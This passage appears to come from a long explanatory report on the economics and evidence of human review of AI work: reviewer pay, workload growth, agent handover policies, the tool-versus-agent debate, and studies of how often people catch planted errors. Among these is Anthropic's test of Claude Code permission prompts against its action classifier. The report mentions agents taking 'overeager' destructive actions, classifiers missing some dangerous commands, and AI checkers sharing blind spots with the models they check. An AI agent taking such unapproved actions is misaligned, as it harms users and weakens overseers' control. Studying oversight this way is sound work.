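So far the accountant has treated the firm's losses as personal ones. An employee might not, and a firm usually cannot see how carefully someone checks the AI's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, found that the pay needed to keep such a reviewer vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. They call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

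Suppose a firm pays a bonus for every return that proves correct, and a careful check costs the accountant $15 worth of effort and catches 80 percent of errors. When 10 percent of the agent's returns are wrong, checking raises the accountant's chance of the bonus by eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $187.50 to make the check worthwhile. At a 2 percent error rate it must be $937.50, and at 0.2 percent, $9,375. The firm pays this bonus on nearly every return, because nearly every return is correct even without a check.

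*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/e. More elaborate schemes may slow that growth, but no scheme based only on accuracy can stop it.

The proof assumes that payments are never negative, so the firm can reward the reviewer but cannot impose a fine. Professional liability does not fit that assumption. A penalty applies only when an error gets through, so it can be very large without costing much on average. But the penalty would have to grow as errors became rarer, and one accountant can lose only so much, while insurance also weakens the penalty's effect.

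Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm may rationally hold back a better AI, let it run unchecked and accept the failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues propose that the firm instead plant known errors and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If the firm plants errors in 5 percent of the returns and the accountant catches 80 percent of those errors, a $375 bonus makes checking worthwhile and costs the firm an average of $15 per return, however rare real errors become. Yin and colleagues designed the method for workers who label data. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and a tax firm would also have to make sure none reached the IRS.

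A firm that can observe checking can pay workers for their effort instead of their results. Huang and colleagues find that workers check under a wider range of conditions when they are paid this way. But effort is hard to record reliably, since a translator can confirm a segment on Taia without reading it.

Knowing where the AI is likely to fail also helps. Suppose 80 percent of returns are simple, with an error rate of 0.5 percent, and the other 20 percent are complicated, with an error rate of 8 percent. The overall rate is still 2 percent. An accountant who checks only the complicated returns, and catches 80 percent of the errors in them, finds 64 percent of all errors in a fifth of the time. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls the ability to judge when to let AI take a task "an incredibly powerful skill".

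### When output grows faster than review time

Reviewers have limited hours, however well they are paid. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this limit as an inequality in which the number of outputs times the review time per output must not exceed the available reviewer hours. AI can make the workload grow by a percentage each year, while hiring and training tend to add hours at a steadier pace. Compound growth eventually overtakes linear growth, whatever the starting margin. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the review staff delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left when staffing is fixed.

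Software can do some of the checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software can do 20 percent of it and people have time for half of the rest, so 60 percent of the work is checked (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). This figure measures only capacity, and the unchecked 40 percent could contain many errors or few.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, apply the capacity argument to code review. They argue that when agents produce changes faster than a reviewer can understand them, the reviewer still has the authority to approve the changes but can no longer judge them. Approval becomes a ritual based on signs such as passing automated tests. They add that more tests can make this worse, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code.

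Romanchuk and Bondar make a conceptual argument and do not measure where the breaking point lies. They also treat a decline in reading as a failure, but under the formula in the tax example, reading less may be the right decision if additional tests remove most of the errors and so lower e. This defence is weakest for the changes they have in mind, which are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong.

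There is some evidence that time pressure weakens review. Naito cites research that found patent examiners search less and grant more patents when they have less time per application, and that those patents are less likely to be valid. Better AI does not necessarily relieve the pressure. In Naito's example, applications to an agency triple while screening halves the error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half.

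Naito limits the argument to fields where anyone can submit work, errors do serious harm, no mechanical test can settle whether the work is right, and a person or organisation is accountable for it. A court receiving briefs fits this description better than an accounting firm, which can turn clients away. The argument also depends on reviewers' output growing slowly. If AI raised that output at the same compound rate as the workload, reviewers would never be overloaded. Naito replies that someone accountable must also verify the AI checker. That is true at first, but people stopped checking each compiler output once they had enough evidence that compilers were reliable.

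When a firm is short of reviewers, a check that saves more than it costs may still not be worth doing, because the same minutes might prevent a bigger loss elsewhere. The firm should start with the checks that save the most per minute, which favours quick checks on figures that are often wrong and expensive to correct.

### When to take control back from an agent

The models above treat each output separately, but an agent's errors can build on one another. For example, a coding agent might misread a failed test, edit the wrong file and then draw a false conclusion from the result. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models how a supervisor should respond to such errors.

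One model uses a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as earthquakes do with aftershocks. The agent has a baseline error rate, and each error adds an increase that fades with time. The supervisor can direct the work with AI assistance or let the agent run alone. While in charge, the supervisor also decides how much to check, and checking makes each error less likely to lead to another. The best policy balances project quality against human work, checking, risk and handovers.

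Yan and colleagues first tested whether past errors help predict later ones. They fitted the model to records of coding agents and tested it on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 errors. It predicted the timing of errors better than a model without the error history. The result was similar on a second dataset of 9,017 agent decisions. The labels in the coding data were provisional, and the analysis was exploratory.

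They then trained a policy in a simulation. The policy tended to hand control to the person after a cluster of errors and return it to the agent after a quiet period. It did better on their combined measure of costs and benefits than leaving either the agent or the person in charge throughout.

The right amount of supervision depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that began with the agent in control, people were in charge 0.9 percent of the time when the tendency of errors to trigger more errors was set to half its standard strength, 46.4 percent at standard strength, and 73.6 percent at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75 to 125 percent of its standard level cut the share of time people were in charge from 76.0 to 13.7 percent. Higher handover costs made whoever started in control more likely to keep it.

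A fixed rule such as Claude Code's, which returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row, follows the same basic idea but does not weigh these costs. The simulation also shows the supervisor every error as it happens, while real supervisors often find out later. A programmer may not discover a wrong edit until the agent has built an hour of work on top of it. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such delays could make steady supervision more valuable, but leave the question for later work. The simulation also assumes that checking is beneficial rather than testing whether it is.

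### Where the numbers come from

To use any of these models, a firm needs the error rate, the catch rate and the cost of an error, and the cost may be the hardest to estimate. Suppose 999 of 1,000 errors cost five hours each and the last costs 20,000. The average is 25 hours, enough to justify checking in the first row of the table. But a firm that examined 100 past errors would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing none of the expensive kind, in which case it would put the average at five hours and stop checking.

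Because of automation bias, the catch rate also depends on the error rate. In the tax example, c stayed at 80 percent when e fell from 10 to 2 percent. If c had dropped to 40 percent, the threshold would be about 32 hours instead of 16.6. Workers can also misjudge the AI. In one variant of Huang and colleagues' model, those who overestimate it delegate too much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misjudgments determine whether a better AI improves the combined result.

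A model of a single task also leaves out the loss of skill. People who rarely do a job get worse at it, and so may get worse at checking it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", in which a person's skill fades when the AI does the work and recovers when the person has to deal with one of its failures. A more reliable AI gives people less of this practice, so they have to work on more cases themselves to keep their skill steady. If skill recovers ten times as fast as it fades, they need to work on half of all cases when the AI fails 10 percent of the time. When it fails 2 percent of the time, they need to work on 83 percent of cases, which takes up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

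## Economic arguments on whether supervised use will last

Checking AI's work may be worth the cost to a firm today but not next year, because AI gets cheaper and more accurate while an accountant's time does not get cheaper. Some writers conclude that supervised assistance is a passing stage and that competition will push people out of most work. Others expect people to stay wherever someone must be accountable for the result or decide what the work should achieve.

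### Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI

The debate began with systems far more powerful than office software. The Singularity Institute was a charity that wanted to ensure that a machine much more intelligent than people would have goals compatible with human goals. In his assessment of the institute, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that it had neglected a safer design, which he called a tool.

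Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains it and its likely effects to a person. Most software keeps the calculation separate from the execution, so programmers could leave out the execution and still have an extremely useful system.

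Tools, as Karnofsky defines them, do less than many supervised products. He would probably call TaxGPT's product an agent even if an accountant reviews every return, because it enters the figures itself.

Karnofsky also accepted that some human review could lapse. For example, if a tool proposed ways to collect more data, its programmers could remove particular review steps once experience showed the process worked as intended. People stopped reading compiler output for much the same reason. Karnofsky answered the objection that rivals would build agents anyway to gain power by saying that this would be reckless and that security measures should be used to stop them. His answer addresses what people should do, but not what a firm under competitive pressure will do.

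### Gwern's argument that agents will win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools because people are slow and costly, systems that act also learn better, and competitors will remove the person from the process.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As one part of a process gets faster, the rest takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an agent takes 45 minutes to prepare a tax return and an accountant takes 15 minutes to check it. Dropping the check makes the process a third faster. If a later agent needs only one minute, dropping the check makes the process 16 times as fast. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where waiting for human review is crippling. An accountant with weeks until the filing deadline cares less about speed, but the 15 minutes of checking still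 costs money.

Gwern adds that people eventually make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But the rules of chess and the definition of winning are built into the program. An accountant may know something about a client that isn't in any of the documents, so accountants could take longer to become a hindrance.

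Gwern's example for learning is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that first learned to predict human moves, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. More generally, a system that chooses what to try next can look for the examples that teach it most. This is a good argument for letting AI act during training, but not for releasing its work unchecked. AlphaGo's bad moves harmed nobody, and a coding agent can likewise learn by running programs on an isolated machine while still submitting its code for a colleague to approve.

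Gwern argues that competition favours autonomous products because customers want results rather than advice. A traveller wants to arrive, so a product that does the driving will beat one that gives directions. Gwern also cites the US military, which by 2019 had begun to retreat from assurances that it would never use fully autonomous drones. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but holds that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. The essay makes a good case for this pressure but gives little guidance on how long a profession with strict rules can resist it.

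### When producing gets cheap faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model around this pressure. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work.) They give each task two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until errors show / reviewer's experience

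A firm automates a task when the cost to automate is below a human wage. It can afford to check the output when the cost to verify is below its verification budget, the most it is willing to spend on safety. This gives four zones, shown here with illustrations from professional work:

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Copying wages from a W-2 |
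| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Code that passes every test but hides a security flaw |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Getting a client to find missing receipts |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Deciding whether to settle a lawsuit |

Catalini and colleagues expect growth in the Runaway Risk zone, where agents are cheaper than people but firms can't afford to check their output, because computing power can grow quickly while reviewers take years to gain experience. For example, if agents are cheaper on 40 out of 100 tasks and firms can afford to check 30 of those, the zone contains 10 tasks. If agents become cheaper on 80 tasks but firms can afford to check only 40 of them, the zone grows to 40 tasks.

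Hiring more experienced reviewers may not lower the cost of checking. If a reviewer with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much.

However, the formula for verification has a weakness in that it combines the cost of making a check with the risk of having missed something. It includes the whole wait until errors come to light, because Catalini and colleagues treat the reviewer as liable throughout. A contract whose flaws might surface in ten years is therefore very expensive to verify, even if a lawyer can find most of them in an afternoon. Much of their claim that long-term work is unverifiable follows from including this wait. A lawyer who reads a cited decision learns the same day whether it supports the brief, however long the court takes to rule.

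### Who pays when nobody checks

Even when a firm has the means to check work, doing so may not be in its interest. In the earlier tax example, with 2 percent of returns wrong and an 80 percent catch rate, checking was worthwhile only if a missed error wasted more than about 16.6 hours. Suppose it wastes 40 hours, ten of the firm's and 30 of the client's. The firm and client together would be better off if the accountant checked every return, but the firm does better by filing them unread.

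Catalini and colleagues call the harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality, because faulty output looks like good work until the damage appears. They see two more reasons for firms to check too little. Checking produces tools and precedents that competitors can use without paying. Buyers who cannot tell checked work from unchecked work also won't pay extra for it, so cheaper, unchecked work displaces checked work.

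Strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit records would make firms bear more of the harm, so they would be willing to spend more on checking. Vendors might also start selling guaranteed results instead of software. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to keep paying expert reviewers where failures are expensive for the firm itself, as in healthcare and finance. On this reasoning, supervision should last longer for a tax preparer who faces malpractice claims than for a seller of machine-translated product listings, whose errors waste a few minutes for each of thousands of shoppers.

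### Where future reviewers come from

Junior lawyers learn to recognise a bad brief partly by writing ordinary ones. Catalini and colleagues argue that automating such routine work removes the training that produces senior reviewers, a problem they call the *missing junior loop*. In their simplified model, experience grows with routine work and deliberate practice, and fades at a constant rate. If automation removes three-quarters of the routine work and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls to a quarter of its former level. If wages stay the same, each check then costs four times as much.

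Catalini and colleagues hold wages fixed in their core model, so checks become more expensive when reviewers lose experience. If pay instead rises faster than skill, as in the example of the reviewer who earns eight times as much, the same formula makes checks cheaper.

They cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where AI mainly replaced people's work instead of supporting it. The decline is consistent with a shrinking supply of trainees, but it does not show that future reviewers will catch fewer errors. A direct test would be to give the same faulty briefs to lawyers who trained before their firms automated junior work and to lawyers who trained afterward, then compare how many errors each group catches.

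Firms could also pay trainees to practise on simulated cases, which AI can produce cheaply. Catalini and colleagues favour this but argue that if software can simulate a task perfectly, it can also automate the task, so simulation cannot prepare people for the newest and strangest cases.

Experienced reviewers face a different problem, the *codifier's curse*. A translator's corrections and a lawyer's edits are useful training data, so checking AI output now makes it cheaper to automate the work later. One expert who refuses to supply such data does little to prevent this if others will sell it.

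### When AI checks AI

A firm short of reviewers can use another model to check the work. These checks get cheaper as computing does, so in principle the firm could afford to verify far more output. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two models may miss the same errors, especially if they have similar designs and training data.

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 tax returns and gets 20 wrong. A second model that catches 80 percent of errors of every kind would leave four. But if 12 of the errors come from an unusual form that both models misread, the second model misses all 12 and catches 80 percent of the other eight. About 14 wrong returns remain, while the firm believes there are four. GitHub offers an option to count Copilot's approval towards the number a pull request requires, which carries the same risk when Copilot also wrote the code.

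Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors are a large problem but do not measure them. The two models could share far fewer errors if the checker comes from another developer or works from different information. Shared errors are less of a problem for conventional software tests, because running a program can reveal a fault that both models missed when reading it. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use an AI's mathematical proof without understanding how the AI found it, provided the proof is easy to check.

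### One model behind both tools and agents

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) argued that more intelligent systems need not be more independent. He compared language models to a forklift, which lets its driver lift more than a champion in a strength contest but has no plans of its own. He estimated that roughly 99.9 percent of the computing power went into training a model to predict text, and that a small amount of further training or instructions turned it into a chatbot or a trading agent. He concluded that the difference between tools and agents was a matter of "specialization" more than competition.

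Barak disagreed with Gwern less than this suggests. His argument was about where a model's ability comes from. He said he was not arguing that people should always stay involved, and he did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits as agents. Developers have since put a larger share of computing into training models through trial and error, which weakens his argument.

His account still explains why supervised products need not disappear when agents arrive. A vendor can sell the same model for both supervised and autonomous use, as Anthropic does through the settings in Claude Code. A translation firm could use one AI system for all its work, releasing routine manuals without review and having a translator check medicine leaflets.

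### Work that someone has to defend

In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) distinguish a piece of work's immediate usefulness from its value to someone who must later justify relying on it. A company can't use even a correct audit opinion if no auditor takes responsibility for it and no records support it. Cheap AI can produce the opinion without the evidence, review history and signature that make it usable. Hydari and Muzaffar call these *accountability assets*.

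Their theory is based on how much effort it takes to verify an output and whether responsibility for it can pass to another party, for instance through a warranty or insurance. Where verification takes little effort and responsibility can be transferred, they expect firms to buy the work from an outside AI service as a component. If either condition fails, the organisation that must answer for the work should keep control of evidence, review and sign-off. A law firm can therefore buy AI drafting, because a lawyer will edit the draft, but the filed version carries duties to the client and the court that the firm cannot pass on, even if every citation has proved correct.

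This argument is a strong reply to the claim that cheap production makes the professional unnecessary. But it better explains why a lawyer would still sign the brief than why the lawyer would read it. If the lawyer signs drafts without reading them, the lawyer is still accountable for them, even though the AI now operates autonomously.

Hydari and Muzaffar also expect boundaries to shift as verification technology, certification and insurance improve. They cite automated investment advice in the United States, where software took over more of the work within the existing rules for registered advisers. They predict that firms will hand over the execution of a task before they can hand over responsibility for it, and that failures may lead customers to demand human review again. They illustrate these propositions with cases from law, auditing and medicine but have not tested them.

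### Work that nobody has specified yet

Even an agent that makes no mistakes has to find out what its user wants. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides a job into many small decisions. The agent can infer the user's wishes for routine decisions, but the user has to state them for novel ones. If a tenth of the decisions are novel, a job with 1,000 decisions needs 100 human choices, and a job twice as long needs 200. Liang assumes that the time for checking, correcting and dividing up the work also grows in proportion to the job. Better agents reduce the human time per decision, but doubling the job still doubles the total human time.

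Long jobs increase the need for human checks because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 36.6 percent chance of finishing 100 steps without an error. To keep an 80 percent chance of no errors between checks, a person must check the work every 22 steps. At 99.9 percent reliability, a check every 223 steps is enough. Longer jobs still take more human time, but a firm that needs a tenth as many checks may employ far fewer reviewers.

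Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth is built into the assumptions, and the simulations apply those assumptions without testing them. The paper's real-world evidence comes mostly from tools of early to mid 2025. Liang also names developments that would break the pattern, above all agents that learn a user's wishes during a job and so ask questions less often as the work goes on.

Another exception is work that software can verify, such as a mathematical proof. An agent's proof of a conjecture may be highly original, but "novel" in Liang's sense refers to wishes that an agent cannot predict. Someone who wants a conjecture settled has few wishes beyond a correct proof, which proof-checking software can confirm. But a person who asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year may see the agent's plan and realize they object to a legally doubtful business. Legal and tax work often involves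 similarly unpredictable wishes, since clients differ in how much risk they will accept.

People can also specify work without examining the result. A programmer might spend a week describing a payment system and then release the agent's code without reading it. Liang's argument gives good reason to think people will keep directing new work, but weaker reason to think they will check the results before release.

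### Observations that would favour each side

The writers disagree about facts as well as about values, and firms could collect evidence on most of the facts:

| Question | Evidence that supervision is a passing stage | Evidence that it will last |
|---|---|---|
| Do reviewers improve the result? | AI alone makes fewer errors than AI with a reviewer, as in chess | Reviewers keep removing more errors than they introduce |
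| Who bears the cost of errors? | Firms release unread work and clients absorb the losses | Claims, insurance premiums and lost clients make unread work more expensive |
| Does answering for work mean reading it? | Professionals sign more work and spend less and less time on each item | Courts, clients and insurers demand evidence of a real review |
| Do AI checkers repeat the first model's mistakes? | Different models miss mostly different errors | Models miss the same errors, and people find them |
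| Do long jobs keep needing people? | Human time levels off as jobs get longer | Twice the work still takes twice the human time |

Firms may not keep human reviewers even if the reviewers are useful. Catalini and colleagues think human review is valuable but expect many firms to drop it, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the harm. Conversely, a profession may require a reviewer's signature long after the reviewer has stopped improving the work, and clients would then pay for a check that finds almost nothing. Insurance prices could help distinguish these cases, because an insurer that covers firms with and without human review has a financial reason to find out whether it reduces losses. If the insurer charges both the same premium, either the reviews prevent few losses or most of the losses fall on people the policy does not cover.

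## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

An insurer has to wait for claims to learn whether human review reduces losses. Experimenters can find out sooner by planting errors in a piece of work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Nobody has a complete list of the errors in ordinary work, because a firm knows only about the ones its reviewers caught or its clients complained about.

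In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) judges a person's use of a tool by how often they accept its correct output and how often they catch its errors. Both rates matter because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but accept none of the correct output.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, in which they worked in an environment built for the experiment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did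 no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other two figures in this table follow from the totals:

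| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so the testers were a weaker backup than their overall catch rate suggests.

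Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In an earlier post, Anthropic called this loss of attention "approval fatigue". But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Unless the timing of that command was random, some of the drop could come from testers who clicked quickly all along and so got through more prompts.

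With so many testers, chance alone could shift the 13.6 percent by only about two percentage points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger concern. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer working on a real project. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the task easier.

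Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in its announcement making auto mode the default. The classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a set of "clearly dangerous" commands is likely to include many such actions. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an earlier Anthropic benchmark in which the system missed 17 percent of real "overeager" actions by agents, compared with 11 percent of the planted commands in this test.

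The headline comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Resilient Cyber cites a benchmark with a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent on real traffic, so the classifier's high score probably does not come from blocking nearly everything.

In the comment *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people cannot keep approving commands carefully but points to the 11 percent that the classifier missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions in high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is good only if people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts and have more to lose, and the experiment tested neither condition.

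### Why people stop looking

A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, so some loss of attention is sensible. But the testers' attention dropped far enough to count as automation bias, because reading a command takes a few seconds and a destructive one can wipe out days of work.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job applications with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters who had the better of two imperfect systems put in less effort, followed its recommendations more often, and made less accurate assessments than those who had the worse system.

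Rare errors are easier to miss even without advice from a machine. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7 percent of the tools. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent, partly because they gave up searching sooner.

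Because of these two effects, the catch rate a tax firm measures while 10 percent of the agent's returns are wrong will probably overstate the share of errors reviewers catch once the agent improves and only 1 percent are wrong.

### Post-editors and fluent mistranslations

Machine translations are often fluent even when they are wrong, so a post-editor who reads only the translation may see no sign of a problem. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* with 24 professional translators, who corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The texts were 325 segments from biomedical abstracts and social media posts. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, for instance by removing a negation, swapping numbers or replacing one enzyme's name with another's.

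Six translators, three for each language, worked without any help in finding errors and corrected 44 percent of the planted ones. All six dealt with a piece of added text, but only three restored a negation whose omission had turned "no significant differences" into "significant differences". One translator corrected a pair of swapped numbers. Nobody corrected any of three wrong acronyms in a group of related segments.

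These translators still removed many errors. Other professionals marked the errors in a sample of 148 segments before and after editing. Major errors fell from 55 to 19 in Italian and from 39 to 24 in Dutch. The planted errors were harder to catch than most because they changed the meaning but left the sentence looking normal.

Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, looked at errors that arose naturally. Three commercial systems translated English abstracts about language technology into French. One group of post-editors consisted of four translators and linguists, and the other of 16 researchers in the field, whom the study encouraged to edit their own publications. For the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, annotators marked each error in the machine translation and what the post-editor did with it:

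| Result | Subject experts | Translators and linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error corrected | 255 | 194 |
| Machine error changed, but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Machine error left alone | 68 | 131 |
| New error put into correct text | 33 | 26 |

The experts left 19 percent of the machine's errors uncorrected, and the translators left 37 percent. Knowledge of the subject helped most with terminology, where the experts' texts had 1.6 errors each and the translators' had 2.6. However, the comparison favours the experts, because an author knows what the abstract should say. There were also only four translators, too few to represent the profession, and some of them were not professionals.

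DeepL's translations scored highest before editing, but the edited versions of Systran's output averaged 89.7 out of 100, compared with 84.5 for DeepL's. Automation bias could explain this if post-editors checked less carefully when they saw better text. With so few abstracts, chance is also a plausible explanation.

Adding another reviewer may help less than a firm expects. *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, an earlier study of the European Commission's translation service, compared the work of post-editors and the revisers who read the texts after them. Where a post-editor had corrected a mistranslation or a wrong term, the reviser was likely to correct the same type of error in the same sentence. The study suggests that the machine's wording influenced both. A reviser who read the source text before the translation might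 be less susceptible but would need more time.

### Programmers and generated code

Programmers can run the code they review, but they still miss planted bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then compared reviews by paid programmers with critiques from a model that OpenAI had trained to find bugs. The model caught more bugs than the programmers, but also reported more bugs that did not exist. Programmers who worked with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone and raised fewer false alarms. Today's models are much stronger, so their lead over programmers in finding bugs has probably grown.

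*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers readily accepted AI suggestions but eventually kept only 52 percent of them. Developers evidently return to generated code after accepting it. The retention rate does not show what share of the errors they caught, however, because some of the deleted code may have been correct and some of the remaining code may be faulty.

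*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* also explains how one careless approval can weaken the next review. Suppose an agent writes a pull request description that links a small interface change to an unrelated problem report. If the programmer approves the description without reading it, later agents will summarise the change incorrectly and may assign it to a reviewer with the wrong expertise. That reviewer then starts with a misleading account of the code's purpose.

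Human reviewers may contribute most when a mistake can't be seen from the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five Python functions and had Anthropic's model Claude review them. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. In later tests, the bugs broke business rules, and Claude's detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on whether the code hinted at the rule. Models from other developers showed a similar range. A programmer who knows that the company never refunds shipping costs can spot code that refunds them, provided they read it. The test was small and had no human reviewers, so it does not measure how often people would catch such bugs.

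### Lawyers and missing arguments

Williams finds that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how likely someone is to catch a failure before it does harm. Courts still rely on careful review by lawyers without knowing how many errors it removes.

How often reviewers catch errors must depend heavily on the type of error. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation or a misquoted ruling, from errors of omission, which a lawyer can find only by repeating the research.

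*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found a similar divide in an experiment on automated reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Psychologists might have noticed some of the gaps from experience, but they would have had the same text to work from.

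Automated citation checking can create extra work. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with injected errors. In the best-performing setup, GPT-5 caught 84.4 percent of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 55 percent. These figures imply that about six in ten warnings were false alarms. A lawyer who learns that most warnings are wrong may start dismissing the correct ones too, as testers dismissed dangerous prompts.

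In law, experiments with human participants have mostly measured the quality of the finished work. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised experiment in which about 100 upper-level law students summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, while the other used it only for final editing. When every student revised a memo with AI, weak drafts often improved, but some strong drafts got worse.

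This could mean that strong students accepted changes they should have rejected. Some decline is also likely by chance, since a memo with an unusually high first mark will tend to score lower when someone marks a new version. Planting errors in the AI's suggested revisions would help separate the two explanations.

### When adding a person makes the result worse

A reviewer can also introduce errors into correct work, as the post-editors did. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 tax returns and gets 20 wrong. An accountant who catches 80 percent of the errors fixes 16 returns. But if the accountant also introduces errors into 2 percent of the 980 correct returns, that adds about 20 wrong returns, and the firm ends up with more errors than it would have had without the review. If the accountant catches only 13.6 percent of the errors, spoiling three correct returns cancels the benefit.

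Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments to find out how often such losses occur. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual convention.

Results varied widely around the average. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when the person was better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decision tasks, such as classifying an image, than on tasks where people created something, though far fewer experiments covered creative work.

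A person who is better at a task is probably also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, reviewers should more often be worse at the task than the AI they are checking, which supports Gwern's argument from chess. However, the experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and in many of them a person made a single judgment with advice from an AI. An accountant, by contrast, may also supply facts about the client that the AI lacks.

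Vaccaro and colleagues also compare average performance, while a firm may care more about a few very expensive errors. A reviewer who introduces ten small mistakes but prevents one disastrous one could be worth having, even though accuracy falls.

### What helps reviewers find more errors

Asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's can prevent them from simply agreeing with it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar interventions with 199 people choosing ingredients for lower-carbohydrate meals. The interventions reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations alone did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a vendor might struggle to sell them.

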